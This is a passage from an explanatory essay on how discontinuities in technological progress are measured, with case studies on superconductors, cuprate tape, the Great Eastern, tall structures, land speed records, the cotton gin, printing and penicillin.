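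The ceiling came from assumptions about Θ and λ, and the equation itself allows much higher temperatures. Cuprates exceeded the ceiling because their pairing does not seem to depend mainly on vibrating atoms. Hydrogen-rich compounds, called hydrides, later exceeded it through the mechanism that BCS theory describes. A hydrogen atom has about a ninetieth of the mass of a niobium atom, so it would vibrate nearly ten times as fast on an equally stiff bond.

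### Two records since 1993

Hydrides reach such temperatures only under enormous pressure, and since the 1990s the record critical temperature has depended on whether measurements under pressure count.

| Year | Record at ordinary pressure (K) | Record at any pressure (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 35 | 35 |
| 1994 | 133 | 164 |
| 2015 | 133 | 203 |
| 2019 | 133 | 250 |
| 2025 | 133 | 298 |
| 2026 | 151 | 298 |

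AI Impacts reports that progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year with the cuprates. The second figure appears to come from a line between the lanthanum cuprate and a compressed hydride of 2015, so it mixes the record at ordinary pressure with the record at any pressure. The record at ordinary pressure rose by 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993 and then did not move for 33 years. The record at any pressure rose by an average of 6.7 K a year from 1986 to 2025. The cuprates therefore began a seven-year burst on the first measure and a lasting change in the growth rate on the second. None of the hydrides in the table was ten years ahead of the trend since 1986.

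Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported the 298 K record, which is at room temperature (about 25 °C), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*. They squeezed an alloy of lanthanum and scandium between two diamonds, together with a source of hydrogen, and heated it with a laser. Their earlier computer calculations had predicted the resulting compound and a critical temperature of 296 K at 250 gigapascals (GPa). The best sample began to superconduct at 298 K under 260 GPa, or about 2.6 million atmospheres. The resistance fell to zero in two of the pressure cells, and a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as expected for a superconductor. The samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small for the usual test of whether a material expels a magnetic field, as superconductors do. The compound also started to break down below 194 GPa, so it can't be used outside the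 press.

Deng and colleagues tried to keep the higher critical temperature that pressure produces after removing the pressure. They started with the mercury cuprate that had held the ordinary-pressure record since 1993, compressed tiny crystals of it to between 10 and 30 GPa, cooled them to 4.2 K and released the pressure suddenly. The crystals kept most of the gain. One had a critical temperature of 158 K under 18.9 GPa and 151 K afterwards. Releasing the pressure at 77 K preserved much less of the gain, giving a critical temperature of only 139 K.

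These temperatures are where resistance starts to fall steeply. Science News (2026) notes that the study did not confirm zero resistance, but considers the result credible because the material was already a known superconductor. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than the 18 K between the two records. The old figure of 133 K comes from a magnetic measurement on these crystals, whereas a resistance measurement on one of them, under slight pressure, had already given 137 K before treatment. Deng and colleagues also saw a possible transition at 172 K in one sample but could not reproduce it.

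The new record is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' formula. At the pace of 1986 to 1993, the extra 18 K would have taken little more than a year, but it took 33 years. The treated crystals are also delicate. The critical temperature of one fell from 147 K to 143 K after it warmed to room temperature.

### Why a high temperature was not enough

Niobium-titanium, the superconductor in most hospital MRI scanners, has a critical temperature of 9 or 10 K, well below the record set in 1941. It succeeded because it is a ductile alloy that factories can draw into long wires that carry large currents in strong magnetic fields. The Tevatron particle collider was using niobium-titanium magnets by 1983, four years before the discovery of YBCO.

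A superconductor stops superconducting if its temperature, the magnetic field around it or the current through it becomes too high. Its critical current density, the most current it can carry per square millimetre, falls as the temperature and field rise. At 77 K, YBCO is already close to its critical temperature of 93 K, so it can carry little current in a strong field. The field enters the material in thin tubes called vortices, which the current pushes on. Vortices waste energy when they move, so manufacturers add microscopic defects to hold them in place.

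Early cuprate wires had more basic problems. Cuprates are ceramics and crack when bent. They also consist of many small crystal grains, and their electron pairs are so small that the disordered boundary between two grains, called a weak link, can interrupt the current. Current also flows poorly from one copper-oxygen layer to the next, so the grains have to point in almost the same direction along the whole wire.

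Manufacturers solved this by growing a very thin cuprate film on a flexible metal tape, with layers in between that align the grains. MacManus-Driscoll and Wimbush report in *Advances in processing and application of high temperature superconducting coated conductors* that one common method aligns the grains to within 2 or 3 degrees on average. In one commercial design, the cuprate is 2.55 micrometres thick and the whole tape is 56, so less than a twentieth of the tape's thickness superconducts. Engineers therefore divide the current by the tape's whole cross-section to get the engineering current density.

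Most uses still need temperatures well below 77 K. By MacManus-Driscoll and Wimbush's efficiency figures, a small refrigerator needs 20 to 30 watts of electricity to remove one watt of heat at 77 K, and as much as 7,000 watts at 4.2 K. But magnets made from cuprate tape usually run at 20 to 40 K. In *HTS Potential and Needs for Future Accelerator Magnets*, Bottura and Bordini (2025) estimate that moving from 4.2 K to between 15 and 20 K cuts the electricity used by particle accelerators' large cooling plants by a factor of four. This saving is useful, but much smaller than YBCO's critical temperature seemed to make possible.

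### Current, length and price

Researchers were growing YBCO films on single crystals within a year of its discovery, but dependable tape took decades to develop. The fusion project SPARC had a target engineering current density of at least 700 amperes per square millimetre at 20 K in a field of 20 tesla, which the best laboratory samples could then barely reach. Molodyk, Samoilenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Development and large volume production of … superconducting wires for fusion*, describe more than 300 kilometres of tape made in nine months, of which 87 percent exceeded the target and about 15 percent exceeded 1,000. Many of the researchers worked for the manufacturer or its customer, but laboratories in several countries made the measurements. According to *Deuterium-Tritium Levitated Dipole Fusion Power Plants* (2026), a newly announced family of tape should reliably exceed 1,000,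 which would be a clear improvement if it holds at the same temperature and field.

The length of a single piece of tape has improved less clearly. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) gives a typical length of 300 metres, and *High Field Magnet Programme* (2025) gives up to about 800 metres. Bottura and Bordini want at least 1,000 metres for accelerator magnets. *Commercial compact fusion triggered REBCO tape industry* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Japanese company has already made kilometre-long tapes.

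Buyers compare prices per kiloampere-metre, the cost of enough conductor to carry 1,000 amperes over one metre. MacManus-Driscoll and Wimbush put niobium-titanium at $1 after thirty years of development, when factories were making 20,000 kilometres a year for MRI. They put cuprate tape at around $100 or more, while Bottura and Bordini give $150 to $200 in 2025. According to the Future Circular Collider report, the tape's price fell to a third in ten years, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't mean that it rose.

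Some of the confusion comes from the unit, price per kiloampere-metre, because the same tape carries different currents under different conditions. At 20 tesla, the samples that Molodyk and colleagues tested carried 220 to 270 amperes at 20 K and 450 to 570 at 4.2 K, so cooling the tape from 20 K to 4.2 K roughly halves its price per kiloampere-metre. Zhao and colleagues give prices of $15 to $30 per metre and a current of over 200 amperes for tape 4 millimetres wide. If the prices are for that width, the tape costs at most $75 to $150 per kiloampere-metre at 20 K and 20 tesla.

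Future prices are also uncertain. MacManus-Driscoll and Wimbush thought that a tenfold increase in production could bring the price below $10, half that of copper. The manufacturer Faraday Factory Japan (2024) reports that its price only halves with each tenfold increase in volume. At that rate, cutting the price from $150 or $200 to the industry's near-term target of $50 would take about 40 to 100 times the volume. Bottura and Bordini estimate that the tape sells for 100 to 200 times the cost of its raw materials, so material costs are not the obstacle.

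None of these series is good enough to measure a discontinuity in years. The figures for current density cover different temperatures and fields, and those for length are scattered estimates from recent years. The fourfold improvement in price per kiloampere-metre between 2012 and 2017 was only a forecast by SuperPower (2015), another manufacturer. The best price series covers thirteen years of purchases by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, all converted to 12 tesla and 4.2 K. It shows cuprates catching up with niobium-tin, an older superconductor for strong magnets. Bottura and Bordini publish it in arbitrary units to keep suppliers' offers secret, but these would be enough for a calculation on an exponential trend, which needs only ratios. However, the series starts about 25 years after the discovery of YBCO, so it cannot show what happened to prices in 1987.

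### Fusion magnets

Fusion reactors finally gave manufacturers a reason to make cuprate tape in bulk. Some designs use magnets to hold hot fuel in place, and their potential output per unit volume grows as the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. Cuprate tape works in fields too strong for niobium-titanium, which allows a much smaller reactor, and a company building one will pay a price that would rule the tape out for ordinary power lines.

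In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Commonwealth Fusion Systems demonstrated a cuprate magnet at 20 tesla, according to Commercial Fusion's *Tokamak Energy's magnet milestone*. The British company Tokamak Energy had reached 26 tesla with a single laboratory magnet in 2020, but its later test of a complete set of magnets reached 11.8 tesla. A list of record fields would mix these very different machines, so it is no better than the price data for finding a jump.

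SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, needs about 10,000 kilometres of tape 4 millimetres wide. At the pace of the 2021 order, making that much would have taken 25 years. By 2025 the world's factories could produce more than 5,000 kilometres a year of tape three times as wide, enough to supply SPARC in about eight months. Commonwealth Fusion Systems moved the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets out of its factory in December 2025 (*CFS delivers its first fusion magnet*). In 2026, 39 years after the discovery of YBCO, the company reported that two of the magnets were in the reactor hall (*Our SPARC fusion facility is now about 75% done*).

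## Ships, buildings and land speed: how the record and the assumed trend are defined

The critical temperature of a superconductor and the price of cuprate tape are different properties, so one can jump without the other. But even when the property stays the same, as with ship size, building height or car speed, an invention's lead over the earlier trend can shrink from centuries to almost nothing, depending on which objects count towards the record and what curve a researcher draws through the earlier ones. Ships and structures account for about half of the 88 discontinuities that AI Impacts found.

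### The *Great Eastern*

In 1858 the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship 692 feet long. It had room for 4,000 passengers and could sail from England to Australia without refuelling. The largest ship of 1855, the liner *Persia*, was 398 feet long.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships, for want of a long series covering all ships. The main metric is builder's old measurement, a traditional estimate of cargo capacity. For a ship of length *L* and width *B* in feet, the tonnage is

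$$T = \frac{(L - \tfrac{3}{5}B) \times B \times \tfrac{1}{2}B}{94}.$$

The *Great Eastern* was 82 feet wide, which makes it 22,990 tons. The largest warships had grown from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or 0.43 percent a year. On that exponential trend, its lead was

$$D = \frac{\ln(22{,}990/3{,}853)}{0.00426} - 3 \approx 416 \text{ years.}$$

Displacement, the weight of water that a floating ship pushes aside, gives 407 years.

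Warships are a reasonable stand-in for all ships. The *Persia* was only 4 percent bigger by tonnage than the largest warship of 1855. The record for all ships was at least as high as the warship record in 1637 and barely above it in 1855, so it can't have grown much faster.

The starting date matters more. An exponential trend that begins with the warship *Queen* in 1839 reduces the lead from 416 years to about 130. Brunel's own ships were growing even faster. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists his *Great Western* at 1,340 gross tons in 1838, the *Great Britain* at 3,270 in 1845 and the *Great Eastern* at 18,915 on completion in 1860. At the rate of growth between the first two, a ship the size of the *Great Eastern* would have been expected in about 1859. Two ships make a very weak trend, but people who had followed Brunel's career had less reason to be surprised than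 those who had followed the navy.

Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the ship's lead at 41 years in length, because a longer ship did not appear until 1899. It puts the lead at 43 years in gross tonnage and 55 in passenger capacity. This method compares the ship with later ones, so it needs no assumption about the earlier trend.

The ship lost money. Its first American venture took in $120,000 against $72,000 in overheads, when the company had expected $700,000, and interest on the company's debts came to $5,000 a day. Grace reports that its cargo holds never filled and that the Far East trade, which Brunel had designed it for, never had enough traffic. After it hit a rock, it was too big to repair by the usual methods. The owners sold it in 1864, and two years later it laid the Atlantic telegraph cable. An engineer with enough iron and willing investors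 can build a much bigger ship whether or not there is demand for it.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 1869

Assuming an exponential trend, warship tonnage had eleven discontinuities of at least ten years' progress between 1637 and 1876. AI Impacts counts six more in displacement, though Grace's summary says eight. HMS *Warrior* produced the largest in 1860, at 77 years by tonnage and 59 by displacement. It was one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, and wooden ships had probably reached their size limit. The wooden frigate *Mersey*, at about 335 feet, was so long that the strain opened its seams.

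All these discontinuities disappear on a different curve. AI Impacts noticed that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a nearly straight line:

$$\frac{1}{T^3} = c\,(t^* - t), \qquad t^* \approx 1869.$$

This is a hyperbola. As the date *t* approaches *t*\*, the right-hand side goes to zero and the predicted tonnage goes to infinity. No warship is more than 10 years ahead of this curve, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead falls to 11 years by tonnage or 13 by displacement.

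For 1858, though, the two curves predicted similar sizes. The exponential trend gives about 3,900 tons and the hyperbola about 4,200, so the *Great Eastern* was between five and six times the expected size on either. Its lead in years over the hyperbola is small because that curve rises to infinity within 11 years of 1858, so even a ship a thousand times larger could not have been more than 11 years early.

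The hyperbola was also a poor forecast. Someone who fitted it to the navy's largest ships in 1701 would have expected infinitely large ships in 1773. Refitting it in 1762 would have moved the date to 1836, and refitting it in 1839 would have moved it to 1866. Yet in 1876 the largest warship in the series was under 9,000 tons. The exponential trend did badly too, since a forecaster relying on it would have been wrong by at least ten years on eleven occasions. Neither curve is a good basis for saying exactly how early the *Great Eastern* was. An accelerating curve also removed optical fibre's apparent lead.

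Grace also found that, across the whole project, the ten trends that looked linear in some periods and exponential in others all contained a discontinuity. The 20 trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to contain one. Perhaps jumps make a trend's shape hard to recognise, but choosing the wrong shape can also produce apparent jumps.

### Changing the unit and changing the curve

A change of unit need not affect the result at all. Suppose the fitted trend is a rising curve *f*, so that *f*(*t*) is the expected value at date *t*. The trend reaches a new value *m* at the date *f*⁻¹(*m*), and the lead is that date minus the date when the value actually appeared:

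$$D = f^{-1}(m) - t_{\text{new}}.$$

Converting every value with an increasing function φ, such as a cube or a logarithm, does not change the lead. The value *m* becomes φ(*m*) and the trend *f*(*t*) becomes φ(*f*(*t*)). Since φ(*f*(*t*)) = φ(*m*) exactly when *f*(*t*) = *m*, the converted trend reaches φ(*m*) on the same date that the original trend reaches *m*.

The lead can change if the researcher assumes a new straight line or exponential in the new unit instead of converting the old curve. For example, the longest ship might grow from 100 to 200 metres in a century, and then a 400-metre ship might appear at once. If all three ships have the same proportions, volume grows as the cube of length, so their volumes are 1, 8 and 64 units.

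| Assumed trend | Lead by length (years) | Lead by volume (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in length, converted for volume | 200 | 200 |
| New straight line in each unit | 200 | 800 |
| Exponential | 100 | 100 |

If the trend is linear, the extra 200 metres of length take 200 years at a metre a year, while the extra 56 units of volume take 800 years at 7 units a century. An exponential trend gives the same number of years for length and volume, just as it gave the atomic bomb the same lead by energy and by blast area.

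Choosing a curve therefore amounts to choosing the unit in which progress is steady. An exponential is a straight line in the logarithm, and the warship hyperbola is a straight line in −1/*T*³. For the *Great Eastern*, measured from the same two warships of 1637 and 1855, the choice gives:

| Unit in which growth is steady | Lead (years) |
|---|---|
| Tonnage | 1,790 |
| Logarithm of tonnage | 416 |
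| −1/tonnage³ | 11 |

Sempere did this calculation for the record time to travel around the world, once in days and once in the logarithm of days. The first flight to take the record, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend in days and 40.5 years ahead in the logarithm. Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead in days and 27.5 years ahead in the logarithm. The logarithm gives the larger lead when a metric is falling, unlike when it is rising. A straight line through falling travel times soon reaches zero, so even an enormous improvement is never far ahead of it. Sempere points out that this line would eventually have predicted negative travel times, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithm here.

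### Tallest ever, tallest standing and tallest building

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* uses several height records, all in metres. One covers every structure ever built on land. Another covers only freestanding structures (not masts held up by cables) that were still standing at the time. A third covers buildings, which must have floors and people using them.

| Structure | All structures ever (years) | Freestanding, then standing (years) | Buildings ever (years) |
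|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Monument, 1884 | 106 | under 10 | not a building |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | about 10,000 | 54 | not a building |
| Singer Building, 1908 | no record | no record | 383 |
| Empire State Building, 1931 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | under 10 | 35 | 90 |

The Eiffel Tower raised the height record from the Washington Monument's 169.3 metres to 300 metres, whether the record covers all structures ever built or only those standing at the time. Its lead over the trend differs between the two definitions only because the trends start at different dates. AI Impacts' straight line for all structures ever built starts with a five-metre structure from about 10,000 BC and rises by 1.4 centimetres a year. Its line for structures standing at the time starts in 1874 and rises by 2.2 metres a year.

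The later start makes sense only for the second record, which covers structures still standing. Lincoln Cathedral reached 160 metres in 1311, and nobody built anything taller until 1884. Meanwhile, damage to the old spires lowered the record for standing structures, and builders raised it several times from 1874 onwards. AI Impacts considers the Eiffel Tower's 54-year lead on this record a robust discontinuity, but not its 10,000-year lead on the all-time record.

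If the record includes only buildings that still stand, St Nikolai in Hamburg was 224 years ahead of the trend in 1874 and Rouen Cathedral was 307 years ahead in 1876, even though both were shorter than Lincoln Cathedral's spire had been more than five centuries earlier.

The Washington Monument's 106-year lead is also sensitive to the height of Lincoln's spire, which the Progressive Policy Institute's *World's tallest buildings, 2600 BCE to present* lists with a question mark. The monument was only 9.3 metres taller than the spire. If the spire was ten centimetres taller than listed, the lead drops below 100 years, and if it was 1.3 metres taller, the lead drops below ten.

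The institute attributes the long stagnation to the weight of stone, which cracks the walls and pillars below if a building rises much above 500 feet. Its list counts Lincoln Cathedral as a building, whereas AI Impacts' trend for buildings starts with a 140-metre building in 1221. Measured against an exponential trend from Lincoln Cathedral to Philadelphia's City Hall (548 feet in 1901), the Singer Building is about 1,500 years ahead instead of 383. It set no record for structures, because the Eiffel Tower was more than 100 metres taller.

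The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is about 830 metres tall. Its height was 90 years ahead of the trend for earlier buildings, but television masts had been taller than any building for decades. One in North Dakota reached 628.8 metres in 1963. Adding the next 201 metres took 46 years, longer than the 35 years it would have taken at the average pace since 1884.

A building's height depends on what counts as its top. The usual standard for ranking buildings counts spires but not antennae. The B1M, a construction news outlet, notes that Merdeka 118 in Kuala Lumpur outranks the Shanghai Tower, although the Shanghai Tower has a restaurant more than 50 metres above Merdeka 118's highest occupied floor.

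### Thirteen months of jet cars

The land speed record rose from 39 miles per hour in 1898 to 763 in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* treats that whole history as one linear trend and finds no discontinuity of more than ten years. The record was furthest ahead of the trend, by about nine years, on 15 October 1964, when Craig Breedlove reached 526 miles per hour in a jet car. That was 58 miles per hour more than his own record of two days earlier, and until then the record had risen by an average of 6.5 miles per hour a year since 1898.

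Treating the past trend as several shorter lines gives discontinuities of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Jet cars produced the first two on 5 and 13 October 1964, and the British car ThrustSSC produced the last two in September and October 1997. From 1939 until October 1964, the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year. The gain of 21 miles per hour on 5 October equalled 12 years of progress at that rate, but less than four years at the long line's rate. Grace thinks using the shorter trends is arguably reasonable because they are so well defined.

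The larger change was in the rate of progress. Breedlove's first jet record, in 1963, beat the 1947 record by only 13 miles per hour. From October 1964 to November 1965, jet cars raised the record at a rate of 164 miles per hour a year, and it then rose by about 2 miles per hour a year until 1983. In year-end figures, the record goes from 407 miles per hour in 1963 to 537 in 1964, a single jump equal to about 80 years of progress at the trend rate since 1939.

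The official record also depended on which cars the rules allowed. Officials at first refused to recognise Breedlove's jet car because it had three wheels and its engine did not drive them. If they had kept to those rules, the record would have risen by only 9 miles per hour between 1947 and the end of 1964.

### Growth-rate changes and missing records

Grace counted 15 of the project's 38 trends as having at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Only five or six of the other 23 trends had any discontinuity. If the connection is real, a jump is evidence that more fast progress may follow. But Grace made the count at a glance and says someone should check it before relying on it.

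Part of the connection comes from the method, because sparse data can turn a modest acceleration into a jump. If progress speeds up from *r* to *R* units a year and the next record comes after Δ*t* years, that record is (*R*/*r* − 1)Δ*t* years ahead of the old linear trend. To produce a ten-year discontinuity, progress must become eleven times as fast if records come every year, but only twice as fast if they come every ten years. Aircraft built up their lead over ships in the same way while they lacked the range to cross the Atlantic.

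The pyramids show both a real jump and a faster rate of growth. The Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC, up from a previous record in the data of 13 metres, and four taller pyramids followed within roughly a century. The last reached 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, was a jump with no run of larger ships after it.

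Missing records create false jumps if progress speeds up between the surviving records, but not if progress is steady, because the formula subtracts the years that have passed. For example, a metric might rise by two units a year until it reaches 600, then by 20 a year for ten years. With yearly records, no step is more than nine years ahead of the trend. If the nine records between 600 and 800 are lost, the same progress appears as a discontinuity of 90 years.

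An earlier record that is too low also makes a jump look larger, as the missing balloons may have done for the Paris Gun. Grace suspects that the 13-metre structure before Djoser, a Mesopotamian temple platform, may have carried a temple of about the same height. A total height of 26 metres would reduce Djoser's lead from about 8,500 years to about 1,800, which is still a very large discontinuity. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, but AI Impacts warns that it may not know about the machines that came before them.

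## Cotton gins, printing and penicillin: why industry-wide measures move more smoothly

Measures that cover a whole industry or country can hide sudden progress, because they can rise smoothly even when one of the technologies behind them improves abruptly. The cotton gin, the printing press and penicillin are all famous breakthroughs, but AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity for any of them.

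Eight of the project's 38 trends fall outside the three most common categories of metric, among them every trend that measures an industry or a society. Only one of the eight contains a discontinuity, compared with 13 of the 16 trends for features of products. Grace considers the industry and society trends too few to draw much of a conclusion from. But there are two reasons, both from simple arithmetic, to expect them to be smoother.

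### One part of the total cost

Suppose that one step in making a product accounts for a share *s* of its cost, and a new machine makes that step *k* times cheaper. The product's cost then changes by the factor

$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}} = 1 - s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

Even if the step becomes free, the total falls only by *s*. Suppose all costs in an industry have been falling by 2 percent a year, and one step makes up 20 percent of the total. A machine that makes the step ten times cheaper puts the cost of that step about 115 years ahead of its trend. The product's total cost falls by 18 percent, which is only about ten years of progress. If the step had made up 90 percent of the cost, the same machine would have put the total 83 years ahead.

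The parts of a real product also affect one another, so a cheaper version of one can make others more expensive. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a model of this in which a change to one part alters the cost of *d* parts, including itself. A simulated inventor picks a part at random, draws new random costs for all *d* parts and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. After many attempts *t*, the total cost follows

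$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)},$$

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. If γ*d* is 1, the cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles. If γ*d* is 3, it falls by only about 20 percent, a common figure for real products.

Progress is slower with more interactions because several random draws have to turn out well together. Suppose γ is 1 and every part costs a tenth of its maximum. An attempt then succeeds one time in 10 if it affects one part, one in 50 if it affects two, and about one in 220 if it affects three.

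In this model, the total cost falls steadily if many parts are equally hard to improve, because their separate gains average out. If one part is much harder to improve than the rest, it comes to dominate the cost, which then stays nearly flat until an attempt to improve that part succeeds. The total number of parts does not change the long-run rate of improvement. Grace had wondered whether trends are smoother when they depend on more parts, but in the model smoothness depends more on the number of bottlenecks.

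Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction about speed on 27 technologies improving by 3 to 65 percent a year. They counted how often patents used six keywords that tend to signal a conflict between parts. The rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of this count, so the keywords account for about a third of the variation. This supports the model, but they did not test how smooth the progress was, and keywords are a crude measure of interactions. According to *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), nobody seems to have devised a generally accepted way to measure how modular a product is.

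### Twenty years to reach everyone

An industry's average output per worker also depends on how many workers use the new machine. Suppose a worker makes one unit a day with the old machine and ten with the new one. If a fraction *a* of workers have the new machine, the average is 1 + 9*a* units a day.

The table shows two ways for the machine to reach every worker in 20 years. With a steady spread, 5 percent of workers get it each year. With a slow start, the share who get it each year rises by one percentage point annually, from 0.5 percent in the first year to 9.5 percent in the tenth, and then declines in the same way.

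| Year | Average output, steady spread | Average output, slow start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 3.70 | 2.62 |
| 7 | 4.15 | 3.21 |
| 8 | 4.60 | 3.88 |
| 9 | 5.05 | 4.65 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 11 | 5.95 | 6.36 |
| 12 | 6.40 | 7.12 |
| 13 | 6.85 | 7.80 |
| 14 | 7.30 | 8.38 |
| 15 | 7.75 | 8.88 |
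| 16 | 8.20 | 9.28 |
| 17 | 8.65 | 9.60 |
| 18 | 9.10 | 9.82 |
| 19 | 9.55 | 9.96 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

If output per worker had been growing by 2 percent a year, the new machine is about 115 years ahead of the trend as soon as it exists. If the machine spreads steadily through the industry, the industry average gets about 18 years ahead of the trend in the first year, gains another 13 in the second, and gains less than ten in any later year. If it spreads slowly at first, the average never gains as much as ten years in a single year, so a researcher would find no substantial discontinuity. The researcher would instead see a change in the growth rate, to about 12 percent a year for two decades.

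### Whitney's gin

Earlier cotton gins used rollers to pinch the fibres away from the seeds. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 used wire teeth to pull the fibres through a narrow metal grate. DPLA's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery* compares Whitney's gin with cleaning by hand, which took an enslaved person about ten hours per pound. Two people with the gin could clean about fifty pounds in that time, 25 times as much per person. But planters already had foot-powered roller gins, and Whitney estimated that a worker using one averaged 25 pounds a day, the same amount per person as with his gin.

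Eli Whitney's figures for his cotton gin vary widely. In September 1793 he told his father that one man could use it to clean ten times as much cotton as by any other known method (*Correspondence of Eli Whitney*). In a letter to Thomas Jefferson, quoted in History Weblog's *struggle to patent the cotton gin* (2020), he put one worker's daily task at fifty pounds, only twice the foot gin's output. He also claimed 1,250 pounds per person, which AI Impacts rejects because credible estimates for slightly later gins are below 400.

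AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* puts the gin 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton ginned per person per day. The paper's credible data come from improved copies, which other makers were building within two years. These copies were 23 years ahead of the previous record. Whitney's original would have been 25 years ahead if it was as good as the copies, and 13 years ahead if it accounted for half the gain.

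Productivity was already growing by about 4 percent a year, so a lead of 23 years over the trend after a seven-year gap means output per person roughly tripled. AI Impacts estimates that productivity grew by 0.05 percent a year before 1747. Against that trend, the same gain would have been a lead of more than two thousand years.

It is unclear whether the new gin made clean cotton much cheaper. It damaged the fibre, but it could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but harder to clean. Almost every plantation had a new gin by 1800, yet the foot gin stayed in use until the mid-1860s. The new gin was therefore probably much better for some growers and no better for others.

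US cotton output shows no obvious jump from the cotton gin. Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830* gives 3,135 bales in 1790, 16,719 in 1795 and 73,145 in 1800. AI Impacts concludes that output was already growing this steeply before the gin, but five-yearly figures alone can't show that, because the gin was invented during the first interval.

FSCJ's *The Creation Of The Cotton Kingdom* gives a crop of about five million pounds in 1793, or 10,000 bales of 500 pounds. Using that figure, output grew by about 47 percent a year in the three years before the gin, 29 percent a year in the next two and 34 percent a year from 1795 to 1800. These numbers are rough, because USDA's *Cotton Crop of the United States, 1790-1911* (1912) takes its output figures for 1790 to 1834 from a Treasury report of the 1830s, some forty years after the gin.

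Exports may have risen more sharply. According to History Weblog's *eli whitney patents cotton gin* (2020), they more than tripled, from 487,600 pounds in 1793 to 1.6 million in 1794. But the 1793 exports were about a tenth of that year's crop, and the trade was erratic. Liverpool's imports of American cotton had fallen by more than a quarter between 1791 and 1792.

The gin could still have mattered a lot even though output rose smoothly, because the crop itself changed. In 1793 nearly all the cotton grown was long-staple cotton from the Sea Islands off South Carolina, and planters had been ginning that type successfully for some time. Short-staple cotton could grow inland, but New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Eli Whitney in Georgia* reports that workers had to separate its clinging seeds by hand. Without the new gin, output might have levelled off once planters had used up the suitable coastal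 land.

The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book is a source for AI Impacts, describes a more gradual change, with most planters already using foot gins for short-staple cotton too. In that case, inland production could have grown without Whitney, though probably more slowly. The South Carolina Encyclopedia attributes the rapid spread of inland production after 1800 to British demand and better transport as well as the gin, and the trend in total output doesn't show how much each contributed.

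### Books by the century

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden. Each estimate is the number of books Western Europe produced in the previous hundred years, with one estimate per century up to 1500 and one every fifty years after that.

Johannes Gutenberg invented his press in about 1439 (AI Impacts' summary wrongly gives 1492). Around then, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, which raised growth from almost twofold to fivefold per century.

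AI Impacts also calculates discontinuities of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550. But the same series has discontinuities of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, when scribes copied every book by hand, so jumps of this size are weak evidence of a new machine.

A hundred-year total also hides the timing of any jump. If yearly production had been flat and then risen tenfold overnight in 1450, the total for the previous hundred years would have been only 9 percent higher a year later and would have taken a century to rise tenfold. If the total were checked only once a century, this slow rise would look like a step again.

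The historians also used different methods for the periods before and after the press. For the earlier period they scaled up from surviving manuscripts, and for the later one they counted printed titles and multiplied by an assumed number of copies. The switch could shift the estimates once, but it can't explain three centuries of faster growth. Buringh and van Zanden suggest that cheaper books gave more people a reason to learn to read, and that the larger market then lowered printing costs further.

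English book prices fell sharply after printing arrived, but they had also fallen sharply in about 1350, perhaps because paper replaced parchment. The later fall looks like a discontinuity if the trend starts after the first one, but could be part of a long decline if the trend starts before 1350. Only 32 price quotations survive from before 1450, too few to settle which trend is right.

In the Netherlands, the price of books fell by about a factor of five between 1460 and 1550, though no prices from before 1460 exist for comparison. One estimate is that printing cut the labour needed for a book by a factor of 341. If other costs had stayed the same, this fall in price would mean that labour had been about 80 percent of the cost of a book. Paper and other costs would then have kept the price from falling much further, however fast the press became.

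AI Impacts wanted to measure how many pages a worker could produce per hour, which is closer to what the press changed. It found no long data series for this, so the best measure for detecting a jump is unavailable.

### A cure that patients could finish

Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American factories were mass-producing it by 1944. It soon became the standard treatment for syphilis. Reported US cases fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds that the largest yearly change, in 1944, equalled only four years of earlier progress. That comparison is weak because the case data begin in 1941.

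The record of syphilis deaths goes back to 1916 and has no ten-year discontinuity either. Its largest departure from the trend, equal to five years of progress, came in about 1940, two years before the United States had produced enough penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis began in 1938 and may explain some of the early decline.

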